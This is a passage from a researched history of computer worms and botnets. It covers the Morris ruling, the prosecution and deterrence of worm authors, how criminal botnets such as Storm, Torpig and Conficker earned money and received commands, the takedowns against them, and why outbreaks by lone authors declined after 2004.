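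In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit largely accepted Morris's account of his intentions. According to the court, he wanted to demonstrate weak security, meant the worm to use little computer time, and underestimated how often copies would reach the same machine. He also expected people to shut their computers down every week or two, which would kill the worm. The main question on appeal was whether it mattered that he had not meant to do damage.

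Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access, and he had some good evidence. A Senate report said the provision would penalise people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data, and a House committee described the offence as "malicious damage".

The court ruled against Morris, mainly because of how the law had changed. The 1984 version required the offender to act "knowingly" both when entering the computer and when doing the damage. In 1986 Congress replaced the first "knowingly" with "intentionally" and dropped the second. Congress had also explained that it wanted to protect people who stumbled into someone else's files, a concern about access. The court concluded that prosecutors had to prove Morris intended to enter the computers without permission, but not that he intended to cause damage.

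Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his authority, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and was allowed to send mail to other machines. The court replied that he had used a hole in the mail program to get into computers, not to send mail, and had designed the worm to guess passwords and spread to machines where he had no account.

Under this ruling, someone who builds a program to enter strangers' computers intends unauthorised access, even if they expect the program to be harmless. If a badly chosen number then crashes those computers, that person is responsible for a crime that includes the damage. Kerr, a legal scholar, notes that another appeal court rejected a similar defence in *United States v. Sablan* (1996).

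But the ruling did not make every accident a crime. The law required prosecutors to prove that a defendant intended to gain unauthorised access, though not that they intended to cause damage. Congress had said that it did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. A researcher whose worm escaped from a test network they believed was sealed could therefore argue that they had never intended to enter anyone else's computer.

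The law could also miss people who intended damage. In a discussion published by the National Academies Press, Mark Rasch, who had prosecuted Morris, said that someone who uploads a virus to a public bulletin board might escape the law, even if they meant to destroy everything on the board, because anyone may use it. A 1994 law then distinguished between intentional and reckless damage. *Virus Writers* (Gordon, 2000) gives the maximum prison terms as ten years for spreading a virus with intent to cause damage and one year for causing damage with reckless disregard.

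Morris received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, and had to pay for his own supervision.

### How the other cases ended

| Author and worm | Age at release | Time until identified | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Morris, Morris worm (1988) | 22 | Days | Probation, 400 hours of community service, $10,050 fine |
| David Smith, Melissa (1999) | About 30 | 6 days | 20 months in prison, $5,000 fine |
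| Onel de Guzman, ILOVEYOU (2000) | 23 | Days | No trial |
| Jan de Wit, Anna Kournikova (2001) | 20 | Days | 150 hours of community service |
| Jeffrey Lee Parson, a Blaster variant (2003) | 18 | About 2 weeks | 18 months in prison |
| Sven Jaschan, Netsky and Sasser (2004) | 17 or 18 | About a week after Sasser | 21 months, suspended, and community service |

Smith's case moved quickly at first. A tip from America Online led to his arrest, while outside programmers were tracing a number that Microsoft software had added to the infected document. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that he could face 40 years in prison. He pleaded guilty that December to spreading a virus with intent to cause damage. But nearly twenty months later, The Register's *Justice mysteriously delayed for ‘Melissa’ author* (2001) reported that he was still free on bail, with no date for sentencing.

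Court papers later showed that the delay was due to Smith's work for the FBI. Within weeks of his arrest, he had begun using a false identity to track other virus writers, according to The Register's *Melissa author helped Feds track other virus writers* (2003). He gave the FBI de Wit's name and address, and recorded online conversations with Simon Vallor, the British author of the Gokar virus.

This help shortened his federal sentence to 20 months. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002) says the guidelines called for 46 to 57 months. A New Jersey court also gave him ten years on state charges, but that sentence ended with the federal one, as Information Security News reported.

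De Guzman never stood trial. The Philippines had no law against releasing a virus, so investigators tried to use a law against the fraudulent use of credit cards and passwords. In June 2000 the country passed an Electronic Commerce Act that made hacking and spreading viruses crimes, but it could not apply to what he had done in May. Prosecutors dropped the case in August.

De Wit turned himself in within days. Lambers (2001), in *Prosecution of Author of “Kournikova” Virus*, reports that the offence carried up to four years in prison, but the police court that heard the case could impose no more than six months. The court considered that this was a first offence and that the damage seemed limited. It dismissed an FBI letter estimating the damage at $166,000 because the letter lacked detail, according to Pinsent Masons' *Kournikova virus author gets community service*.

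The Dutch charge against De Wit included intent to cause damage, unlike the US law in Morris's case. De Wit said he had intended none, but both courts convicted him. Including intent in the definition of the crime therefore did not guarantee that a careless author would be acquitted.

Punishments bore little relation to the harm the worms caused. ILOVEYOU infected at least half a million machines and its author went free, while Parson went to prison for a Blaster variant that infected about 48,000. Much depended on the country, the author's age and how useful he was to investigators. The German court sentenced Jaschan as a juvenile because he had written his worms before he turned 18.

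### The Microsoft reward

Jaschan's arrest was the main success of a reward programme that Microsoft announced in November 2003. The company set aside $5 million and offered $250,000 for information leading to the conviction of whoever wrote the original Blaster worm, and another $250,000 for Sobig. It made the same offer for Mydoom in January 2004. In May 2004, people who knew Jaschan asked Microsoft's German office whether it would pay for the name of Sasser's author. The police arrested him that week, and two informants shared $250,000 after his conviction in 2005.

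Nobody earned the rewards for Blaster, Sobig or Mydoom. A reward can work only if somebody besides the author knows who wrote the worm. Rewards are therefore useful for catching young authors who want to impress their friends, and they might discourage some of them from boasting. They are little help in catching someone who works alone and tells nobody.

### Whether prosecution deterred anyone

The judge in Smith's case said a prison term was needed to deter others, according to The Irish Times' *Creator of Melissa virus jailed for 20 months*. Gordon had already looked for a deterrent effect after Smith's arrest. All 11 virus writers in her 2000 survey said the arrest had made no difference and would make none in the long run. Of 16 antivirus researchers, eight thought it had made a difference, seven thought it had not, and one was unsure.

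Virus writers might deny being afraid even if they were, and some of their longer answers were less defiant. One said that after the arrest people had become afraid to share code and an important server had shut down. Another thought the arrest had probably scared off a few beginners. But some people at a hacker conference told Gordon that a ban on writing viruses would make them more likely to write one, because they saw it as an attack on free speech.

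She also counted the new viruses reported on users' computers each month and found no obvious drop after well-known arrests or convictions. These counts are better evidence than the opinions, but still weak, because the numbers were noisy, reports lagged behind releases, and nobody knows how many viruses would have appeared without the arrests.

Gordon suspected that punishment came too late because, by the time a court passed sentence, the people who had known the offender had often lost interest in viruses and newcomers had taken their place. Smith waited more than three years from release to sentence. Some authors also got mixed messages. Tech Monitor reported that the mayor of de Wit's home town had tentatively offered him a job, and a German security company hired Jaschan before his trial.

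The chance of being caught probably mattered more for deterrence than the length of the sentence. One antivirus researcher in Gordon's survey compared the problem to smoking in Hong Kong's lifts. He often smelled smoke in them despite the HK$5,000 fine, and he had never heard of anyone having to pay it.

Worm authors had similar reasons for confidence. Halstead and Righetti mark the type of attacker as uncertain or unknown for nine of the 13 major worms released by 2004. Among the 13 worms' authors, only Smith is known to have gone to prison for his worm. His 20 months average out to about seven weeks per worm across all 13. The short times in the table above are misleading, because investigators found some authors within days but never found most of the others.

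Releases continued after the famous cases. ILOVEYOU appeared five months after Smith pleaded guilty, and Slammer, Blaster and Sobig.F all appeared in the year or so after he was sentenced. Parson released his Blaster variant in the same period, and Mydoom and Netsky followed his arrest. The prosecutions therefore did not deter everyone, though they may have deterred some would-be authors.

An arrest could also help by stopping the person arrested, even if it deterred no one else. Sophos attributed about 70% of the virus infections reported to it in the first half of 2004 to worms written by one teenager, Jaschan.

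However, removing one prolific author still leaves the risk from a large population. Halstead and Righetti asked experts and forecasters how likely it was that at least one hobbyist hacker would, if able, be willing to release a data-destroying worm within a year. The median answers were 90% among experts and 99% among forecasters. Only four experts and 13 forecasters replied, but the estimates are plausible for a group of roughly a million hobbyists. Even if the threat of prison stopped 99% of those who would otherwise release a worm, a few might remain.

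## From vandalism to profit: criminal botnets from 2003

From about 2003, criminals found several ways to earn money from infected computers, and this changed what they wanted from a self-spreading program. Criminals who earned a little from each machine every day had to keep control of the machines, whereas a vandal could be satisfied with one spectacular day. They also had to avoid annoying the machines' owners, who might otherwise notice the infection and remove it.

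Suppose an infected machine earns one cent a day. A worm that infects a million machines earns $10,000 if it crashes them so often that their owners remove it within a day. A program that runs unnoticed on 10,000 machines for 300 days earns $30,000, and far fewer people try to find out who wrote it.

### What an infected machine could earn

Much of the early money came from spam. Mail providers had begun to refuse messages from IP addresses known to send it, so spammers needed other people's computers with clean records. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, write that this pressure led to the large modern botnets. The infected machines soon lost their clean records too. Of those in the study that reported back on their spam deliveries, 81% appeared on a widely used blocklist. Most of these were already listed when the team first saw them receive orders, and the rest were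 typically added about an hour and a half later.

Sobig, an email worm that appeared in six versions between January and August 2003, was an early source of such machines. It installed software that let spammers send mail through the victim's computer. Most versions were programmed to deactivate on a set date, and a new version usually followed within weeks. The author probably wanted to replace old versions with better ones, which suggests more planning than in most earlier worms. The last version, Sobig.F, was programmed to fetch further instructions from 20 computers on 22 August, but network operators disabled nearly all of them in time. Sobig.F was still easy to notice because it flooded mailboxes around the world.

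A botnet's controller can also send a website so much traffic that customers can't reach it, then demand money to stop. Online bookmakers were good targets because a day offline during a major race could cost them more than the ransom. In 2006 a Russian court sentenced three men to eight years each in prison for extorting money from British bookmakers this way. Other botnets recorded banking passwords.

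Someone who controlled infected machines could also rent them out. Jeanson Ancheta, a 20-year-old from Downey, California, began doing this in 2004 with a modified version of a program already in circulation. He sold access to up to 10,000 machines at a time and advised buyers on how many they would need to shut down a particular site. But he earned much more from advertising companies that paid for each installation of their software. According to US prosecutors, he and an accomplice collected more than $107,000 by installing it on over 400,000 infected computers, or about 27 cents per computer. He varied the timing and pace of the installations so the companies would not become suspicious.

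Some of the infected machines belonged to the US military, including a naval weapons centre. In May 2006 a court sentenced Ancheta to 57 months in prison, almost three times as long as David Smith's federal sentence for Melissa. Melissa had disrupted email across the country, but most of Ancheta's victims probably never learned that he had used their computers.

### How a botnet gets its orders

After infecting a machine, a typical bot program contacts a command server, reports that it is ready and waits for commands. Early botnets, including Ancheta's, often used ordinary chat channels for this. The controller typed a command into the channel, and every connected machine carried it out. This was easy to set up, but if defenders shut down the channel or the server, the controller lost control of the whole botnet at once.

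Storm, which began spreading in January 2007, made its servers harder to find. Its emails led people to websites that offered a greeting card or a joke and persuaded visitors to download the program. Each newly infected machine tested whether computers elsewhere on the internet could reach it. Reachable machines became *proxies*, which passed messages along, and the rest became *workers*, which sent spam. Workers found the proxies through a *peer-to-peer* network, in which the infected machines kept track of one another without a central directory. The proxies passed the workers' requests to a few master servers, which the botnet's owners probably ran themselves.

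Storm therefore still had central servers, but the workers never contacted them directly. If one proxy disappeared, its workers switched to another.

Other botnets used *generated domains*. A domain is a website's name, such as example.com, which anyone can register for a few dollars if nobody else has it. Each infected machine calculated a list of meaningless names from the current date and tried to contact them. The botnet's owners ran the same calculation, registered one of the names and put their command server there. If defenders shut it down, the owners could register another name from the next list.

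Defenders who took the program apart could calculate the names too. They could then register the names first and point them at a *sinkhole*, a server of their own that gave the infected machines no orders. Owners had the advantage because they needed only one working name, while defenders had to block every name on the list. But an owner who failed to register a name in time could lose the whole botnet, as happened to the owners of the Torpig botnet in 2009.

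### What Storm and Torpig earned

Claims about how much botnets earned varied widely. A security specialist at IBM reportedly said that Storm's spam made "millions and millions of dollars every day". Kanich and colleagues wanted to measure the earnings without sending spam themselves, so they joined Storm and altered the spam it was already sending.

The researchers let Storm infect eight computers under their control, which became proxies. During the study, 75,869 workers connected to them. When a master server sent a worker its instructions, the team replaced the links in the spam with links to its own harmless copies of the advertised websites. One copy was an online pharmacy that showed an error message when a visitor tried to check out. The other offered a greeting card program that only reported back that someone had run it. The team also filtered out visits by search engines and other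 researchers.

| | Pharmacy | Greeting card |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the workers had orders to send | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Messages accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Attempted purchases, or people who ran the program | 28 | 316 |

Over 26 days, the pharmacy spam led to 28 attempted purchases, fewer than one for every 12 million messages. All but one were for "male enhancement" products, and together they would have totaled $2,731.88. The team estimated that its proxies handled about 1.5% of Storm's workers. By that estimate, the whole botnet's pharmacy spam averaged about $7,000 a day in revenue over the whole period, or $9,500 a day when the campaign was active. Sent continuously at the active rate, the spam would have brought in about $3.5 million a year.

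This estimate is rough because it rests on only 28 purchases. Chance alone could put the true average over the 26 days anywhere between about $5,000 and $10,000 a day. The team also could not check whether the customers would have completed their orders, and it warned against applying its results to other spam. Still, the measurement is much better evidence than the claim of millions a day, and it makes that claim look very unlikely for the pharmacy business.

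Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's owners were probably sending the pharmacy spam themselves, because few outside customers could have made a profit at the reported rental price. Renting a botnet reportedly cost a little under $80 per million messages, so this campaign would have cost over $25,000, about ten times its sales. The pharmacy probably also kept about half of each sale. The pharmacy spam and the messages that spread Storm went to nearly the same mix of email providers, which also supports the conclusion.

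The greeting card messages produced one infection for every 265,000 sent. By F-Secure's estimates, Mydoom had needed only a few hundred messages per infection in 2004. The two figures are not fully comparable, but Storm clearly had to send an enormous amount of mail to grow. Its owners could send that much because they used other people's computers.

Torpig stole passwords and card numbers. It infected the computers of people who visited legitimate websites that criminals had tampered with. When a victim opened a bank's login page, Torpig could add a form to collect further details. The form appeared on the bank's real page, with the correct address and padlock, so it could easily fool even a careful customer.

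*Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) describes how the researchers took control of Torpig for ten days in January 2009. They had noticed that its owners did not register all its weekly domains in advance, so they bought the names for three upcoming weeks. Torpig did not verify the server's identity, so the infected machines sent their stolen data to the researchers. The first 359 machines made contact almost a week early, apparently because their clocks were wrong. Wrong clocks had also kept Code Red spreading past its stop date.

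The researchers replied to each machine with a simple acknowledgement. They could have sent new settings that might have stopped some of the theft, but they worried about side effects on critical computers, for example in a hospital. This was a sensible precaution after Welchia. They passed the stolen data to the authorities and internet providers so that those organisations could warn the victims. On 4 February the botnet's owners used a second program on the same machines to change how Torpig calculated its domains, and the researchers lost control.

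Over the ten days, 182,800 infected machines contacted them from about 1.25 million internet addresses. Counting addresses would have exaggerated the size of the botnet almost sevenfold, mainly because machines' addresses changed, as with Code Red. One machine used 694 addresses. Within a single hour, however, the numbers of addresses and machines were nearly equal. The discrepancy over ten days is a good reason to distrust any botnet estimate based on counting addresses over weeks or months.

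The machines sent in logins for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions, as well as 1,660 card numbers. Thirty of the card numbers came from one person, who took orders for a call centre from home. At the black-market prices in a report by the security company Symantec, the data was worth between $83,000 and $8.3 million, a wide range because its prices for a bank account ranged from $10 to $1,000. The low figure comes to about $8,300 a day, slightly more than Storm's estimated average from pharmacy sales, and Torpig's owners could have sold this data without advertising or shipping pills.

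Torpig's owners may also have had customers. Each infected machine carried one of 12 labels, which did not affect how the program worked but appeared on all the data the machine sent. The researchers thought the most convincing explanation was that different customers paid for different shares of the data.

### Why Conficker's owners barely used it

Conficker was a network worm like those of 2001 to 2004, but it also built a botnet. It appeared on 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study by the Rendon Group for the US Department of Homeland Security, gives figures from a research network that monitored the outbreak. At first, about 3,000 infected machines an hour were probing the network, most of them carrying older programs. Fifteen hours later, the number was 115,000, so Conficker infections must have doubled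 at least every three hours or so.

Unlike Slammer, Conficker limited how much of a computer's processing power and bandwidth it used, so its victims were less likely to notice it. A second version, released in late December, also spread through USB drives and weak passwords, and disabled antivirus programs.

Each infected machine tried 250 generated domains a day. In February 2009, the people fighting the worm, many of them volunteers from companies and universities, formed the Conficker Working Group with Microsoft and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names. ICANN waived its fees, and the companies and countries that managed domain names agreed to register or block the generated ones. By 12 February, the group had secured every Conficker domain for the next ten days. Conficker's owners protected their commands with encryption, so the group could cut them off from the infected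 machines but could not take over the botnet as the researchers had with Torpig.

The owners responded with a third version that generated 50,000 domains a day under more than 100 endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. Stone-Gross and colleagues calculated that registering them all at normal prices would have cost at least $91 million a year. Each machine tried only 500 of these names a day. If the owners registered a single name, a given machine had a 1% chance of trying it that day, and the owners would have needed about 100 names to raise the chance to 63%. The new design therefore slowed the owners down too, but the infected machines could now also pass updates directly to one another.

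In March 2009, the group failed to block a few domains. The Rendon Group gives the number as two in one place and three in another, and attributes the mistakes largely to human error. Nearly a million machines received the third version. The group then persuaded most of the countries to help, and on 1 April, when the machines began trying the longer list, it blocked all the names. Some of the generated names already had owners. One belonged to Southwest Airlines, which had to redirect it to keep millions of infected computers from overloading its website.

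A week later, the owners used the direct connections between machines to install a spam program and a fake antivirus product meant to frighten people into paying. They programmed the update to remove itself on 3 May, which suggests that they had rented the machines out for a month. They never released another version.

Conficker's creators may have done so little with one of the largest botnets ever built because they had attracted too much attention. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) summarises an account by the journalist Mark Bowden, who drew on an article in a restricted US government journal. According to Bowden, most experts now think Ukrainian criminals built Conficker for large-scale theft and were surprised by its growth, which made it "too hot to use". The worm's first version fits this account, since it checked for a Ukrainian keyboard, perhaps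 to avoid breaking local law.

The blocking must have helped, because it cut the owners off from the millions of machines that still ran the older versions. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the owners also stopped using the machines with the third version, which the April update proved they could still reach. Even members of the group thought that a determined owner would eventually have found a gap in their defences. There is little public evidence for suggestions that Conficker was a state's weapon or a distraction from other botnets. Fear of being caught is the most plausible reason the owners gave up machines they could still control.

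Some people did make money from Conficker. WUSF (2011) reported that Ukrainian authorities had arrested people who leased part of the botnet to steal money. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) says that close to a million people bought the fake antivirus product, for $50 to $100 each, and that police later arrested members of the $72 million fraud ring behind it. These figures probably include sales that the ring made in other ways, because the April update reached at most about a million machines, and nearly every owner would otherwise have had to pay within a month.

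### Mariposa and the buyers of kits

Conficker's owners were skilled programmers who adapted quickly to defenders' countermeasures. The Spanish group behind Mariposa, a botnet that defenders discovered in 2009, had bought its program from a Slovenian programmer, who sold it as a kit called Butterfly Bot at prices starting at a few hundred dollars. The group used the infected machines to steal logins and card details and rented some of them to other criminals. When Spanish police announced the arrests of three men in March 2010, investigators said the men had no advanced hacking skills. The men had still collected personal data from more than 800,000 people.

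In December 2009, security companies and researchers took over the domains that controlled the Mariposa botnet. While trying to regain control, the botnet's leader revealed his identity by mistakenly connecting from his home internet address instead of through the service he normally used to hide it. He briefly succeeded and flooded one of the companies with traffic, which also disrupted the connections of other customers of its internet provider.

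The figure of 12.7 million infected computers that news reports often gave for Mariposa was a count of internet addresses. At Torpig's ratio of addresses to machines, it would correspond to fewer than two million computers, which is still a very large botnet for people who could not have written the program themselves.

Jan de Wit had used a free toolkit in much the same way to make the Anna Kournikova worm, but the Slovenian programmer's users paid him, which gave him a reason to keep improving his kit and helping them. Arresting one group of buyers also did not stop the others. Two of the Spanish suspects later asked for jobs at Panda Security, one of the companies that had helped to stop them. In 2013, a Slovenian court sentenced the kit's author to almost five years in prison.

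### How long the takedowns lasted

In November 2008, two network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers ran the command servers of several large spam botnets. They acted after a Washington Post reporter sent them evidence. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost overnight, but it returned to its old level by about March 2009. The computers were still infected, so the botnets' operators only had to reconnect them to new servers.

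The owners of Srizbi, one of the largest of these botnets, regained control in about two weeks. Its machines had a backup list of generated domains, and the security company FireEye registered those names before the owners did, but could not afford to keep doing so. The Conficker Working Group remembered this failure, which is one reason free registration mattered so much to it.

The group's own blocking lasted far longer. Six years later, Conficker's owners had still not recovered the botnet, but nearly a million machines remained infected. The group considered these remaining infections its biggest failure. Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole's records to compare 62 countries, and found that the national centres some of them had to help people clean their computers had no visible effect on how fast Conficker disappeared. The comparison may be a little unfair to Germany's centre, because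 much of the country's work against the worm took place before the centre opened. But the worm seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP, which suggests that few people were removing it.

An infected machine that gets no orders can still be infected by other programs through the same weaknesses. Asghari and colleagues found that some Conficker victims also had GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole bank logins. Some internet providers may have thought machines that got no orders were too harmless to justify contacting their owners.

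Courts gave defenders stronger powers. In February 2010, Microsoft obtained a US court order that disconnected 277 domains used by Waledac, the spam program that Conficker had installed the year before. In March 2011, another order let Microsoft and US marshals seize the command servers of Rustock, then one of the world's largest sources of spam. Rustock never recovered. A month later, a court allowed the US government to replace the command servers of Coreflood, which stole bank logins, and send infected machines in the United States a command to stop running the program. Coreflood started again whenever the computer restarted, so the government's server had to keep sending the command until the owners removed the program.

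Peer-to-peer botnets took longer to stop because seizing one server was not enough. Sality, a virus first seen in 2003, connected up to a million machines this way. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that US authorities and their partners redirected its traffic to a sinkhole on 31 August 2026.

The largest current campaign is Operation Endgame, which European and North American police forces began in 2024. It targets the programs that criminals use to break into computers, steal passwords and prepare for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Albanian Daily News' *Global Cyber Strike Disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC Malware Networks* (2026) carries Europol's announcement of a June 2026 phase, in which police and companies acted against 326 servers and 142 domains, recovered 27 million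 stolen logins and restricted the use of more than €41 million in cryptocurrency.

The newest phase followed on 12 November 2026. Otto (2026) reports in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* that nine countries took part and targeted Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC. The police seized 235 servers, according to *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (Zorz, 2026). Gootloader's operators found victims without a worm. They infected websites and manipulated search engines so that people looking for something else would click on a dangerous result, according to *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (Politie, 2026), a statement by the Dutch police. The police and their partners cleaned 681 of these websites and seized 218 domains.

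Police had already targeted StealC in June. They had to act against it again less than five months later, either because its operators had rebuilt it or because the first action had missed part of it.

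## Why outbreaks by lone authors became rare after 2004

As criminals moved to quieter methods, large outbreaks by amateurs nearly stopped. Halstead and Righetti list 17 major worms released between 1998 and 2023. Thirteen appeared before 2005, almost two a year, and the other four appeared over the next 19 years, about one every five years.

### The list of major worms

| Period | Major worms | Spread at least partly by email | Used an elite exploit | Released by individual hackers |
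|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2004 | 13 | 10 | 2 | 3, and perhaps 5 more |
| 2005–2023 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Halstead and Righetti define an *elite exploit* as one that works on widely used software, needs no action by the victim and gives the attacker extensive control of the machine. Of the four later worms, criminal groups ran Storm and Conficker, while North Korea released WannaCry and Russia released NotPetya, both in 2017.

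The list is adapted from a dataset by Tom Johansmeyer, who studies the economic losses from cyberattacks. To qualify, a worm must have hit a "significant number" of companies, and at least one public estimate of the damage must exceed $800 million. Johansmeyer told Halstead and Righetti that more than 25 companies would definitely be enough and more than ten plausibly would. He adjusts old losses for inflation, according to his essay for War on the Rocks. Without this adjustment Sasser would not qualify, since the original estimate of its damage was $500 million.

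The damage estimates are poor. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) admits that many come from popular articles that give no method, and that he often had to rely on his own judgement. Melissa is on his list because he set aside the FBI's estimate of $80 million as an outlier and used $1.3 billion instead. The list also surprisingly omits Blaster, Netsky, Bagle and Mirai, a 2016 worm that infected cameras and routers.

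Halstead and Righetti also distrust the damage figures, but they found no reason to think the exaggeration had changed over time. It may well have, because several of the largest figures come from the security company Mi2g, which produced its estimates about twenty years ago. A worm that did as much harm in 2012 might never have received such an estimate, and would then be missing from the list.

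The list therefore probably overstates the decline somewhat, but a ninefold drop is too large for bad data alone to explain. The infection counts, which don't depend on the damage estimates, also indicate a decline. Klez, Nimda, SirCam, Sobig and Swen each reportedly infected more than a million machines between 2001 and 2003, and no individual's worm on the list has done so since 2004. Johansmeyer's newest version of the list runs to 2024 and adds no worm after NotPetya.

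### Safer settings in Windows

In early 2002 Microsoft made security a company-wide priority and began training its programmers in it. Microsoft later counted 49 vulnerabilities in the first two and a half years of Windows Server 2003, compared with 84 for the previous version. This was progress, but a worm can spread through a single vulnerability, and most computers still ran older software. Slammer, Blaster and Sasser all appeared after the effort began.

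Microsoft also changed how it delivered patches. *Anyone Else Seeing this Error?*, by Jenkins, Kalligeros and colleagues (2020), describes how Windows users once had to download patches from a website themselves. From 2000 Windows could check for them automatically, but only if the user turned this on. In October 2003 Microsoft began releasing patches on the second Tuesday of each month, so administrators could plan for them.

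The biggest change came in August 2004 with Service Pack 2 (SP2), a free update for Windows XP. It turned on automatic updating unless the user objected. It also turned on a firewall, which started before the network connection did, according to Microsoft's *Here’s why SP2 is such an important update for Windows XP*. A firewall that refuses unexpected connections can stop a worm like Blaster or Sasser even on an unpatched machine.

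Halstead and Righetti write that the new default raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%. They took these figures from Jenkins and colleagues, who cite *Planet Scale Software Updates* (Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and colleagues, 2006). Gkantsidis and colleagues found that more than 90% of the users they observed had every security patch, but they observed only computers that used Microsoft's update service. Computers that never contacted the service were probably the least likely to have the patches, so the share among all Windows users must have been lower.

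In three days of update requests recorded for the same study in January 2006, about 80% of the internet addresses appeared on the first day. Most of these computers could therefore learn of a new patch within about a day, whereas most of the machines vulnerable to Code Red had taken sixteen days to get the patch. The difference matters because Code Red, Slammer, Blaster, Sasser and Conficker all appeared at least two weeks after the patches for the flaws they exploited.

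The growth equation shows roughly how much patching slows a worm. Code Red's first outbreak had about 360,000 targets and a K of 1.8 per hour, so it needed about 7 hours to infect half of them. If owners had already patched 90% of those machines, K would have been 0.18, and the worm would have needed about 58 hours to infect half of the remaining 36,000.

However, SP2 spread slowly, and older versions of Windows did not get it. *Windows XP SP2 Penetration Hits 60 Percent* (Bekker, 2005) reports that Microsoft had distributed 218 million copies by mid-2005, when Windows XP had an estimated 371 million installations. Companies were slower to install it. Some of the new settings caused problems in dozens of applications, and Microsoft let organisations block the update for 240 days. Only 24% of corporate XP desktops had SP2 by April 2005, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Slow Corporate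 Rollout for Windows XP SP2* (2005).

The timing also suggests that SP2 was not the only cause. Sasser, the last worm by an individual on the list, appeared more than three months before SP2 came out, and a year later a large share of PCs still lacked the update. But one year without a worm proves little by itself, since the list has none from 2002 either.

Internet News' *Has Microsoft Made Security Strides?* reports Microsoft's claim that users of Windows XP Service Pack 2 (SP2) were "13 to 15 times less likely" to be infected by some of the most common malware than users of earlier versions of XP. Microsoft was praising its own product, and people who installed the update early may have been more careful. Still, the gap is large enough that SP2 probably helped. Network worms remained possible, and Conficker infected millions of Windows machines in 2008 and 2009.

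### Mail filters and blocked attachments

A firewall does little against a worm that the user starts by opening an attachment, and 10 of the 13 early worms spread at least partly by email. Defenders had to block those messages or keep the attachments from running.

Microsoft introduced a new mail filter, SmartScreen, in 2003 and said the next year that it caught more than 90% of spam. Google now claims that its own filters catch over 99.9%. If each infected machine would otherwise infect five others, deleting 90% of the messages is enough to make an email worm die out. With 99.9% deleted, the worm would have to send 200 times as many messages to keep spreading. These are the companies' own figures for spam, however, and filters may miss a new worm until someone updates them to recognize it.

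A mail program that blocks dangerous types of attachment doesn't have to recognise the particular worm. Microsoft offered such blocking for Outlook before the Anna Kournikova outbreak of 2001. SP2 made Outlook Express, the free mail program many home users had, check attachments more consistently, according to US-CERT's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004).

Storm's history fits this explanation. It was the only later worm on the list that spread by email. Its first messages, in January 2007, carried the program as an attachment, but its messages later that year linked to websites instead. Storm also needed far more messages for each new infection than Mydoom had.

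There is less evidence that people had become more careful. In eWeek's *Microsoft*, the company's Garms says people were "still clicking on attachments" after SP2, despite all the education programmes. Netsky was still the fourth most common malicious program Microsoft was removing from customers' computers. If people were about as easy to fool as before, email worms must have declined mainly because of changes in software.

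### Effort, fear and money

Writing malicious software may also have become more work. In *The MalSource Dataset* (2018), Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero examined the source code of 456 malicious programs from 1975 to 2016. They estimate that a typical program took about one person-month to write in the 1990s and 10 to 20 by the mid-2000s, while a few later ones took hundreds. Halstead and Righetti cite the study for a rise from one month to ten between 2000 and 2018, but its text suggests that the rise was earlier and faster.

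Nobody measured how long the authors actually worked. Calleja and colleagues used a standard formula based on ordinary software projects:

effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.05

Zeus, a 2007 program that stole bank logins, had 61,752 lines, which the formula converts to about 180 person-months of work. A 400-line program would take just under one. The formula counts copied code as new work, although Calleja and colleagues found a great deal of copying, in some cases thousands of lines. *MASCOT* (2025) extends the same kind of measurement to 2025, so this objection applies there too.

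Longer programs also don't show that worms had become harder to write. Only 58 of the 456 programs were worms, and many of the longest were botnets and remote-control tools with web pages for their operators. Criminals may have written more code because they wanted more features. The same method gives estimates of two person-weeks for ILOVEYOU, two person-months for Sasser and eight person-months for Mydoom, so a worm that took one person about two months to write could still cause a major outbreak in 2004.

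Fear of prosecution matches the timing of the decline about as well as Windows XP Service Pack 2 does, since German police arrested Sven Jaschan, who wrote the Sasser worm, in May 2004. But earlier arrests had produced no obvious drop in new viruses.

The shift to crime for profit explains well why professionals avoided conspicuous outbreaks, but less well why a teenager who wanted to impress his friends would stop causing them. Some young programmers may have started making money from malware instead, as Jeanson Ancheta did when he began renting out infected machines in 2004, but nobody has counted how many did.

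### WannaCry and NotPetya

In 2017 anyone could download exploits that normally only a few states had. If worms had been rare because exploits were scarce, new worms should have followed.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed the most important of these exploits, EternalBlue, by 2012, and used it for spying for at least five years. It attacked an old file-sharing system that Windows computers still included and that many exposed to the internet. An attacker could take full control of a machine without a password and without the victim clicking on anything. About 400 million systems were vulnerable before the patch.

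A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue and other NSA tools. The agency warned Microsoft in early 2017, so the patch came out before the leak.

| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 February | Researchers find an early version of WannaCry that cannot spread by itself |
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May | North Korea's WannaCry begins to spread |
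| 27 June | Russia's NotPetya begins to spread |

WannaCry searched the local network and random internet addresses for vulnerable machines and used EternalBlue to enter them. It then encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. It infected about 230,000 systems but brought in only about $250,000, partly because of errors in how it handled payments.

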